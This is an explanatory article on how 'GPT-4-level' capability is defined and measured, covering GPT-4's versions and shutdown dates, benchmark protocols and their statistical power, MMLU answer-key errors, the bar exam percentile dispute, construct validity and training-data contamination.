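# Defining and measuring "GPT-4-level" capability in benchmarks and forecasts

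## What does "GPT-4-level" mean, and which GPT-4 does it refer to?

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. It takes text and images as input and produces text. OpenAI pre-trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, then fine-tuned it using human ratings of its answers to shape how it responds to users. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the text as partly public and partly licensed. It gives no figures for the model's size, the computing power used in training or the make-up of the data, citing competition and safety.

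GPT-4 soon became a standard of comparison for other models, and people began to call a rival "GPT-4-level" when they thought it was at least as capable. There is no agreed test for this. OpenAI has not published the details of how it built GPT-4, so outsiders can only compare its outputs with those of other models, which they can do in many ways.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an early and prominent use of GPT-4 as a threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter on 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, and it now has 31,810 signatures. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable", but it did not define "more powerful" or provide a test for it. A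 laboratory that wanted to comply would also have had to judge a system's power before training it. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models, but reported that other capabilities remained hard to predict. An outside inspector could not have compared training budgets either, because GPT-4's was secret.

People also use the phrase when they say that open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run, have caught up with GPT-4. Users can reach GPT-4 itself only through services that OpenAI or its partners control. The claim that an open-weight model has reached GPT-4's level is therefore partly about control, because nobody can withdraw a model once others have copies. The usual evidence for the claim is a table of test scores, and its strength depends heavily on which scores the developer chose to include.

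The term "GPT-4-level" most needs a definition when it is used in forecasting questions. Participants assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of a future event until the question closes. Written resolution criteria then determine whether the answer is yes, no or a particular value. For example, two people could look at the same model on the closing day and disagree about the answer to "Will anyone release an open-weight model as capable as GPT-4 by the end of next year?"

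### Three choices behind the phrase

Most comparisons rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. The tester must also choose a prompt format, the exact text wrapped around each task. Few-shot prompts include a few solved examples before the real question, and chain-of-thought prompts instruct the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI used five solved examples when it ran GPT-4 on MMLU, 25 on a test of school science and none on a test of programming. Another model's score is comparable to GPT-4's only if the tester used a similar format or can show that the difference does not matter.

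Anyone who calls a model GPT-4-level has therefore made three choices, usually without stating them:

- the **reference version**, the particular release of GPT-4 that serves as the standard;
- the **yardstick**, the test, vote or index on which the two models meet, including its prompt format;
- the **matching rule**, which says how close the scores must be, and with what certainty, to count as a match.

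Let s(M) be the new model's score on the yardstick and s(V) the reference version's score. The new model matches the reference version if s(M) ≥ s(V) − d, where the matching rule sets d. If d is zero, the new model must score at least as high as the reference version. If d is positive, it can score up to d lower, and if d is negative, it must score at least |d| higher.

A hypothetical example shows how much the label depends on the reference version, the test and the allowed shortfall, d. Suppose a company releases a model called Alder in spring and an updated Alder in autumn, and a rival then releases Birch. On a general-knowledge test of 1,000 questions, the spring Alder scores 80% and Birch scores 81%. Birch is "Alder-level" if the spring release is the reference version, this test is the measure and d is zero.

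Changing one of these choices can change the answer, and none of the resulting answers is wrong. The autumn Alder scores 84% on the same test, so Birch falls short if that is the reference version. Birch also falls short if the test is a programming test on which it scores 52% and the spring Alder scores 60%. With the spring Alder and the general-knowledge test, Birch still falls short if the rule requires a lead too large to be luck. If the two scores are independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 1.8 percentage points, so Birch would need a lead of about 3.5 points to pass the usual 95% test, but it leads by one. Under a lenient rule, with d at five points, Birch matches even the autumn Alder.

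The open letter's wording, "more powerful than", is also stricter than "at least as capable as". A model exactly as capable as GPT-4 is GPT-4-level but falls outside the proposed pause.

### The versions of GPT-4

When the Future of Life Institute published its letter, the public had access to one version of GPT-4, but others followed. Developers' programs send requests to OpenAI's models through an interface called an API, and each request names a model. Some names refer to one fixed release, which OpenAI calls a snapshot, while others are pointers that OpenAI can move from one snapshot to another. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), dated 13 June, introduced a second GPT-4 snapshot and announced that the name "gpt-4" would point to it from 27 June. Unchanged programs that requested "gpt-4" then received a different model, and developers who wanted the original had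 to request "gpt-4-0314", the March snapshot.

OpenAI next announced GPT-4 Turbo, on 6 November 2023 (Crouse, *OpenAI DevDay*, 2023). It described the model as "the next generation" of GPT-4, more capable and cheaper, and able to take in the equivalent of more than 300 pages at once. In *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI presented GPT-4o, which also handles audio and video, and claimed that it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. The table gives the main releases and their shutdown dates, which come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of models it is withdrawing, and from the November 2026 edition of that list.

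| Version | Snapshot name | Date of release | API shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June update | gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, preview | gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | 26 March or 23 October 2026 (OpenAI's list has both) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | April 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
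| GPT-4o, first snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, later snapshots | gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

Whether GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o count as "GPT-4" is a matter of convention. Someone who wrote "GPT-4-level" in mid-2024 could have meant any of the models in the first five rows, and OpenAI described the later ones as better. Even the launch figures mix two models. OpenAI took its exam results from the fine-tuned model and most of its benchmark results from the base model, which had only been pre-trained. OpenAI found that the two did equally well on average on the exams' multiple-choice questions, so the mixing may matter little there, but the same may not be true of other kinds of task.

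A model is also distinct from the application people use it through, and OpenAI decides which models run in ChatGPT. Engadget's *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture* reported that GPT-4 would leave ChatGPT on 30 April 2025 but remain available to developers through the API. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and also stayed in the API. The "GPT-4" label in ChatGPT may not have been exact either. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, one user claimed that the model under that label had been some form of GPT-4 Turbo since November 2023. Although this claim did not come from OpenAI, it illustrates why trying "GPT-4" in ChatGPT is weak evidence about a particular version.

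Tools and scaffolding complicate the comparison further. Scaffolding is software around a model that controls what the model sees, calls it repeatedly and passes its output to other programs. Along with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI launched a kit for building assistants that can search documents and write and run Python code. A model that can run code can compute whether a number is prime, while a model that can't has to work through the divisions in text or guess. Comparing one developer's model with tools to GPT-4 without tools is therefore a comparison of two systems, and the result may reveal little about the models themselves.

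### Did GPT-4 change between March and June 2023?

The choice of reference version would matter little if the versions were nearly the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested whether they were. They put the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, and of its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5, and compared the results. Their first version, of July 2023, covered four kinds of task; they later added more. The GPT-4 results include these:

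| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (primes only, first version of the study) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Is this number prime? (primes and composites, final version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", with chain-of-thought prompting | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", without it | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Programming problems solved by the output exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
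| Programming problems solved once extra text is stripped | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions answered through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion-poll questions that the model was willing to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |

(A number is "happy" if replacing it again and again by the sum of the squares of its digits ends at 1.)

The collapse on prime numbers made the headlines. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated, and they took the study as proof.

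In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that readers had confused capability with behaviour. They define a capability as something a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour as what it does in response to a particular one. Pre-training produces the capabilities, but it takes months for the largest models and is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap, happens regularly and can bring out or suppress a capability. Updates are therefore likely to change behaviour a good deal while capabilities stay much the same.

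In the prime-number test, all 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version called nearly all the numbers prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. In most cases, neither version carried out the divisions. The March version listed the possible divisors and then stated that none of them worked. On this reading, the score fell from 97.6% to 2.4% because the model's default guess changed from prime to composite.

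The final version of the study supports part of this. The June version's 51.1% on the mixed set is about what random guessing would give. The March version's 84.0% is harder to explain as pure guessing, since always answering "prime" on an even mix would score 50%. The composites may explain the gap, because Narayanan and Kapoor had removed those with small factors, which are easy to spot. So the March version probably had some advantage at this task, under this prompt, but a far smaller one than the headline figures suggested.

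The reply is even stronger on programming. Chen and colleagues had sent the models' output straight to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the website could not run, and its score fell to 10%. Once they removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. The update had made GPT-4 better at solving these problems, although it followed the instruction to return only code less reliably.

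The agent shows the same effect in reverse. It was ready-made scaffolding that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and it expected replies in a set format, which the March version often failed to follow. In one case the researchers examined, the model had found the right answer but the software reported an error. The March version's score of 1.2% therefore reflects both the model and the scaffolding.

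The reply has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence of lost capability, which is weaker than evidence that none was lost, and the expectation that capabilities don't change rests on a general account of how companies update models. OpenAI did not publish what it changed in June. It wrote in July 2023 that most of its measures had improved with new versions but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". James Zou, who co-wrote the drift study, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 is getting better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also granted that a user whose prompts stop working gains little from hearing that the capability is still there.

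The table matters more than the dispute for the meaning of "GPT-4-level", because it contains real counterparts to the invented case of Alder and Birch. The March version is far better at counting happy numbers with chain-of-thought prompting, but the June version is slightly better without it. On code, the June version scores lower than the March version if the tester runs the output unedited, but higher if the tester cleans it first. In both cases, a detail of the test reverses the ranking of the same two models. Two versions with similar total scores can also differ in their individual answers. On the medical exam, their scores were about four points apart, but 12.2% of the answers had changed. In lecture slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor raised the general problem of whether a test measures something in the model or an artefact of the prompt.

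### Which versions can anyone still run?

OpenAI first planned to withdraw the original GPT-4, the March 2023 snapshot, within months of its release, but extended its availability until at least June 2024 after developers complained. OpenAI shut it down in the API on 26 March 2026. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, where in March 2025 it listed 6 June 2025 as the snapshot's retirement date.

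OpenAI was due to shut down the June 2023 version, the April 2024 Turbo and the first GPT-4o on 23 October 2026. By 18 November they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns, so they are presumably gone. The only other versions in the table above that are still available are the two later snapshots of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Nobody else can run a retired snapshot, because OpenAI never released the parameters, whereas anyone who kept the files of an open-weight model of the same age can still run it.

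Once the reference version is shut down, nobody can test it on newer benchmarks, rerun an old benchmark with a better prompt format, or repeat a test whose result looks odd. In the 2023 argument, Narayanan and Kapoor could write 500 new questions to check the prime-number result because both snapshots were still running. Today they could only re-score the answers that Chen and colleagues saved and published. Re-scoring would still expose the formatting problem in the code, but it could not show how the March version would answer new questions.

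Later comparisons must therefore use scores published while the model was available, statistical methods that link old tests to new ones, or a related model that is still available. The last option is the easiest, but its results are also the easiest to misread. A tester who compares a new model with GPT-4o today is using a different reference version and, if OpenAI's claims about its own models are right, a more capable one than the GPT-4 of March 2023.

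## What do GPT-4's published benchmark scores establish?

Nobody can test the March 2023 version of GPT-4 any more, so most claims about its level rely on the scores OpenAI published at launch. The main scores are below, with GPT-3.5's for comparison.

| Test | What the model has to do | Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer four-option exam questions in 57 subjects | 5 | 86.4% | 70.0% |
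| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a short description of an everyday event | 10 | 95.3% | 85.5% |
| ARC, challenge set | Answer multiple-choice questions from school science exams | 25 | 96.3% | 85.2% |
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function that fits a description and passes a set of checks | None | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems written in words | 5, with chain of thought for GPT-4 | 92.0% | 57.1% |
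| Uniform Bar Exam | Sit a simulated version of the US exam for new lawyers | (exam format) | 298 out of 400, "~90th" percentile | 213 out of 400, "~10th" percentile |

(This ARC is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. It has nothing to do with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are a separate series of tests.)

These numbers became the usual thresholds for GPT-4's level, largely because they were easy to copy. A developer who wanted to show that a new model had caught up could put GPT-4's 86.4% next to the new model's MMLU score without running GPT-4. The scores establish that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on every test in the table, by margins too large to be due to chance. They are much weaker evidence when a rival scores within a few points of GPT-4, which is when people usually argue about whether a model is GPT-4-level.

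### Gemini Ultra and the importance of the protocol

Google's *Gemini* (2023) introduced a family of models that competed with GPT-4. The report, published in December 2023, gave an MMLU score of 90.04% for the largest model, Gemini Ultra, and cited a previous best of 86.4%, which is GPT-4's launch score. That looks like a lead of 3.6 points, but the two models had taken the test under different protocols. (A protocol is everything about a test run apart from the model: the prompt format, the number of attempts and the way the tester extracts a final answer.)

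OpenAI had shown GPT-4 five solved examples and taken its answer. Google had Gemini Ultra write out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough of the 32 attempts agreed on an answer, that answer counted. If they did not, Google used the answer that the model gave directly, without any written reasoning. It chose the required level of agreement on a separate set of questions. Google's table calls this method "CoT@32", and it also contains the figures for a fair comparison:

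| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each model (the headline) | 90.04% | 86.4% | Gemini Ultra, by 3.6 points |
| 32 chains of thought for both | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra, by 2.8 points |
| Five solved examples for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |

The ranking of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU depends on the protocol, so a claim that one matched the other is incomplete unless it names the protocol. The 32 attempts added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's. Google published all four figures, and there is a reasonable case for its choice. If the aim is to compare capability rather than behaviour, the best available protocol is the right one, and Gemini Ultra was ahead under it. However, the five-example result is probably the better guide for a user who asks a question once and reads one answer, without 32 attempts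 and a vote.

The two GPT-4 figures may come from different models. OpenAI measured its 86.4% on the base model, while Google measured its 87.29% through the API in November 2023, when the name "gpt-4" pointed to the fine-tuned June snapshot. Google's table gives the month but no snapshot name.

Other scores also depend on how the test is run. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag with ten solved examples in OpenAI's test, but 92.3% with one example when Google ran it through the API. On GSM8K, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may be partly due to prompting, since Google's table lists chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4's score but not for GPT-3.5's.

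Newer models seem less sensitive to the wording of simple questions, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. But Epoch found that scaffolding still makes a large difference on tests in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task. In February 2026, for example, Epoch upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. It changed the scaffolding, the test environment and the limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. Epoch gave the new set-up a new version number, re-tested the main models and removed the older results from its default graph (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

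### How large a difference can each test detect?

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its developers could have written. A model that scores 67% on one set would probably score a little more or less on another set of the same difficulty. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, based on 14,042 questions. Its HumanEval score of 67% has a standard error of about 3.7 points because the benchmark has only 164 problems. To find the smallest significant difference between two models with similar scores, we multiply the standard error by √2, because both scores are uncertain, and then by 1.96 for the usual 95% test.

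| Test | Questions | GPT-4's standard error (points) | Lead needed to pass a 95% test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| ARC, challenge set | 1,172 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.7 | 10 |

Under each of the two protocols used to compare Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU, the gap between the models is far too large to be sampling error. Both comparisons are sound, but they disagree because the protocols differ, so adding more questions would not resolve the disagreement.

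Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 74.4% on HumanEval, against GPT-4's 67.0%. The gap is 12 problems (122 solved versus 110), or about one and a half standard errors, so on these figures alone Gemini Ultra's lead could well be luck. A shortfall of the same size would be equally weak evidence that a model was worse than GPT-4.

The calculation treats the two scores as independent, which overstates the uncertainty when both models answer the same questions. The models will tend to fail on the same hard problems, and only the questions that exactly one model gets right are evidence of which is better. If d is the share of such questions and the scores are close, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n). If d is 20% on HumanEval, the lead needed falls from about 10 points to about 7. But this calculation requires both models' results on each question, which a table of total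 scores does not include.

Small tests are still in use, such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on it with various prompts and settings, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch saw variation of this size even when it kept the implementation the same.

### Errors in MMLU's answer key

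The standard error covers only the chance variation from which questions are in the test. It doesn't account for faulty questions or wrong answers in the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The estimate is based on MMLU-Redux, a subset of the questions that researchers checked by hand, looking up the original source where they could find it. They labelled each faulty question by type, such as a wrong answer in the key, no correct option, more than one correct option, or a question too unclear to answer. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

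If the estimate is right, roughly 900 of the 14,042 questions are faulty. A lead of 0.8 points, the smallest that passes the 95% test above, is about 110 questions. Both models are graded against the same key and may lose the same marks, so faulty questions don't necessarily distort a comparison. They can if one model has learned the key's wrong answers, or if the faults are concentrated in subjects where one model is strong.

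Errors in MMLU's questions matter more for claims about an absolute level. MMLU's developers estimated expert human performance at 89.8%, and Google described Gemini Ultra as the first model to exceed it. Its margin of 0.24 points is too small for the test to support that claim, because it is less than one standard error and far smaller than the share of faulty questions.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab developed a way to find suspect questions from the pattern of models' answers. For example, a question that strong models miss and weak models get right may have a wrong answer key. They applied the method to nine widely used benchmarks and had experts review the flagged questions. At best, 84% of those questions were flawed. Repairing a benchmark is harder than finding its faults. The MMLU-Redux researchers found it difficult to correct MMLU automatically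 using their error labels.

### Was GPT-4 in the top 10% on the bar exam?

GPT-4's bar exam result received more publicity than any of its benchmark scores. Half the marks on the Uniform Bar Exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. Researchers who worked with OpenAI gave GPT-4 a simulated exam and reported 158 points for the multiple-choice half and 140 for the written, a total of 298. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270. OpenAI said the result placed GPT-4 in around the top 10% of test takers.

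Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the percentile and found no source for it in OpenAI's report. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulation had mentioned in a footnote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found a chart from Illinois that fits this description, for the sitting of February 2019. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. The choice of comparison group makes a large difference:

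| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time July candidates (estimate) | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | ~45th or ~48th | ~69th | ~15th |

The last two rows are estimates because no official distribution exists. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, twice the published mean for the multiple-choice half, because the examiners scale the written half to match. Martínez then used New York's pass mark and pass rate to calculate the standard deviation, σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean and z is the point on a standard normal curve below which the failing share of candidates lies. For the last row, Martínez removed everyone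 who scored below 270 and calculated GPT-4's position among the rest.

Martínez's paper gives both 45 and 48 as GPT-4's percentile for the whole exam in that row, and 45 appears to be right. If 298 is at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, the standard deviation must be about 34, so about 30% of them score below 270. Of every 100 candidates, about 70 then score 270 or higher, and GPT-4 outscores 32 of those 70, or about 45%.

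The score of 298 is itself uncertain, because GPT-4's accuracy here also depended on the prompt. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original 75.7%. But it got 70.9% right with the bare instruction "Please answer the following question" and 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included solved examples. Among July candidates, those results are at the 70th and 95th percentiles for that half of the exam.

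The score on the written half is less reliable. The graders were lawyers, but they had no training in marking this exam and did not report using an official marking scheme. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose marks are unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. GPT-4 also did much worse on other writing exams, such as the Advanced Placement exam in English literature for US school students, where OpenAI put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

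According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the simulation rejected Martínez's conclusion. The estimates depend on a normal curve and on figures from one state, but the objection to the February group depends on neither, and the July chart alone lowers the result to about the 68th percentile. Martínez does not dispute that GPT-4 passed, since its score was 28 points above the pass mark, which leaves plenty of room for marking errors. It is therefore fairly safe to say that GPT-4 passes the bar exam, but "top 10%" is a poor threshold.

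### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

Even if the bar exam percentile had been right, it would not have shown that GPT-4 was a better lawyer than 90% of candidates. The exam does not cover the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work. GPT-4 did worst on the written tasks, which are closer to legal work.

The general question is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examines it in a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, about half of the benchmarks were meant to test something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half came with an argument that they measured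 what they were meant to. In 38% of cases the developers had reused existing benchmarks or exams, which increases the risk that the questions were in the models' training data. Only 16% of the studies used rigorous statistical methods to compare models, so many of the reported wins could be due to chance.

HellaSwag, which researchers describe as a test of common sense, is a good example of the problem. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. Google then trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred more steps on extracts from the websites behind HellaSwag's training questions, and its score rose to 96.0% with only one example in the prompt. That little training is unlikely to have added much common sense. More likely, the test also measures familiarity with a certain kind of web text, and GPT-4's lead may partly have reflected its training data.

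One way to check a test's validity is to compare its scores with those of other tests across many models. Its scores should rise and fall with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 benchmarks. The approach requires results from many models, so it can't be applied to GPT-4's launch table alone.

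A benchmark score can be useful for comparison even if the benchmark has poor construct validity. If another model gets 86.4% on MMLU under OpenAI's protocol, it has matched GPT-4 at answering MMLU questions, whatever ability these involve. Calling that model "GPT-4-level" without naming the test is a claim about tasks that nobody has tested, and it needs evidence that MMLU scores predict performance on them.

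Careful screening does not guarantee a sound test either. Epoch AI reviewed SWE-bench Verified and labels it "Flawed", even though 93 software developers helped screen its 500 tasks and three of them checked each one. Epoch had earlier estimated its error rate at 5–10%.

### Why the old thresholds no longer separate models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Some of the benchmarks used to test GPT-4 were nearly saturated in March 2023. A perfect score would have beaten GPT-4's by only 3.7 points on ARC and 4.7 on HellaSwag. There were 33 points left to gain on HumanEval and 13.6 on MMLU, minus any that faulty questions put out of reach.

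Most of the room for improvement on MMLU and HumanEval has since gone. Epoch AI cites scores of 93% on MMLU for OpenAI's o3 and 99% on HumanEval for its o4-mini, both released in 2025. That means o4-mini failed about two of HumanEval's 164 problems. o3's score is close to the share of MMLU questions without known faults, so some of its remaining "mistakes" are probably errors in the answer key. A model that scored 95% on MMLU might be better than o3, or it might match the key's wrong answers more often.

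A score above 86.4% on MMLU therefore places a current model above GPT-4 on that benchmark but gives almost no information about how far above. The threshold is still useful for small, cheap models that might fall short of it, but leading models are already known to exceed it.

Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but the original GPT-4 often has no score on them. When Epoch compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it could not find results for the March 2023 release on GPQA Diamond or on two sets of difficult mathematics problems, MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME. It used the June 2023 snapshot instead for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, but had to use GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for Mock AIME.

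## How does benchmark contamination distort comparisons with GPT-4?

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Much of the text used in pre-training comes from the web, and most benchmark questions are on the web too. A model trained on a test question can get it right by reproducing a memorized answer, so contamination can raise a benchmark score above what the model would achieve on new questions of the same kind.

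A comparison with GPT-4 involves two models, and either may be contaminated. Suppose each model's score s is the sum of a, the score it would get on new questions, and c, its gain from contamination. The difference between the challenger M and the reference version V is then

s(M) − s(V) = [a(M) − a(V)] + [c(M) − c(V)].

If both models gained equally from contamination, the second bracket is zero and the comparison is fair, although both scores are too high. If GPT-4 gained more, its published score is too high a threshold, and an equally capable challenger falls short of it. If the challenger gained more, it can match GPT-4's score without being as capable.

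Contamination probably inflates later models' scores more than GPT-4's. GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021, while later models were trained on a web that contained more copies and discussions of the same benchmarks.

### How test questions get into training data

The simplest route to contamination is a verbatim copy of the benchmark in the training data. Benchmark developers usually publish their questions and answers as files, which the programs that gather web text for pre-training can collect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several other routes, including blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions, fine-tuning data in the style of a benchmark, and model developers who deliberately add test questions to training data to climb a leaderboard.

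Paraphrases and translations of test questions can also reveal the answers. A Chinese version of an English exam question shares no words with the original, but a model trained on both languages can learn the answer from it.

A less obvious route to contamination is synthetic data, which is training text that another model has written. If that model has memorised test questions, it may reproduce them. For example, developers have fine-tuned models on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises generated by an OpenAI model. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) found that CodeAlpaca contains versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. One asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise so common that the overlap may be a coincidence, though a model trained on it still benefits. Competing models trained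 on GPT-4's output may have inherited some of its contamination this way.

Near-identical tasks are the hardest cases to classify. Many benchmarks come with a training set that developers may train models on, but some of its questions can be almost the same as those in the test. In the MATH benchmark, for example, one test problem is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and one training problem is to count those divisible by 11. Yang and colleagues found 79 such overlaps in MATH's 5,000-question test. In the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, they found a training question that differs from a test question only in its names and numbers. They left open whether this counts as contamination, since a model could learn the solution pattern from it without learning to solve other problems.

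### What did OpenAI find in GPT-4's training data?

OpenAI checked GPT-4's pre-training data for test questions and published the method with its launch results:

1. It removed all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training text, which left only letters and digits.
2. It picked three 50-character passages at random from each question, or took the whole question if it was shorter.
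3. If any of the three passages appeared in a training document, it counted the question as contaminated.
4. It discarded the contaminated questions and calculated a new score from the rest.

OpenAI checked all of HumanEval and a random sample of 1,000 questions from most of the other benchmarks. It also used the method on the exams. The main results are below.

| Test | Questions flagged | GPT-4's score | Score without flagged questions |
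|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | ~0.6% | 86.4% | Not reported |
| GSM8K | ~1% | 92.0% | Not reported |
| ARC, challenge set | ~3.4% | 96.3% | Not reported |
| DROP (reading comprehension, sample only) | ~21% | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 39% | 163 | 169 |

The missing scores on unflagged questions can't differ much from the published ones. Even if GPT-4 got every flagged MMLU question right (0.6% of the total), its score on the rest would be (86.4 − 0.6)/99.4, or 86.3%. The same calculation for ARC gives 96.2%. The contamination OpenAI could detect therefore had almost no effect on these two thresholds.

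On HumanEval, the fall of 1.4 points is about two problems, well within the standard error of 3.7 points. The two scores imply that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems and 66% of the others. With only about 41 flagged problems, this difference could easily be luck. Even so, it shows how contamination in GPT-4 can raise the score that other models must reach to match it. A model with no contamination that scored 66% would miss the published threshold but beat GPT-4's score on the clean problems.

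GPT-4's LSAT score went up when OpenAI removed the questions it had flagged as possibly contaminated. On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged questions right and 84% of the rest. OpenAI had searched the training data for the text of each question or its context but not for the answer, so a match doesn't prove that the model knew the answer. The exam may just have quoted a published passage. That probably also explains why the check flagged 92% of the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, one of GPT-4's worst results.

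The check also misses some copies, as OpenAI acknowledged. Fifty letters is about ten words of English, so changing one word in every ten can be enough to hide a copy, and translating the text hides it completely. Random sampling also misses some partial copies. If a share f of a question's passages is in the training data, three random picks find at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − f)³, which is 49% when f is 20%. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a more thorough method, which still looks for exact matches but tests every 50-character passage that starts at a new word and calculates the share that appears in the training text.

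*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing every exact copy of a benchmark question from training data may leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussion threads, which together can be enough to point a model to the answer.

OpenAI did not check GPT-4's fine-tuning data for contamination, which it considered unlikely because that dataset was much smaller than the pre-training dataset. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat or improve its contamination checks, since the training data is secret.

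Other developers' contamination rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because their definitions differ. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI's own check changed from looking for shared runs of eight words for GPT-2 to 13 words for GPT-3. Google's check for its PaLM model counted a question as contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-word runs were in the training data. Meta reported that over 10% of MMLU's questions were highly contaminated for its Llama 2 models, while OpenAI reported 0.6% for GPT-4, but much of that gap could come from the difference in methods.

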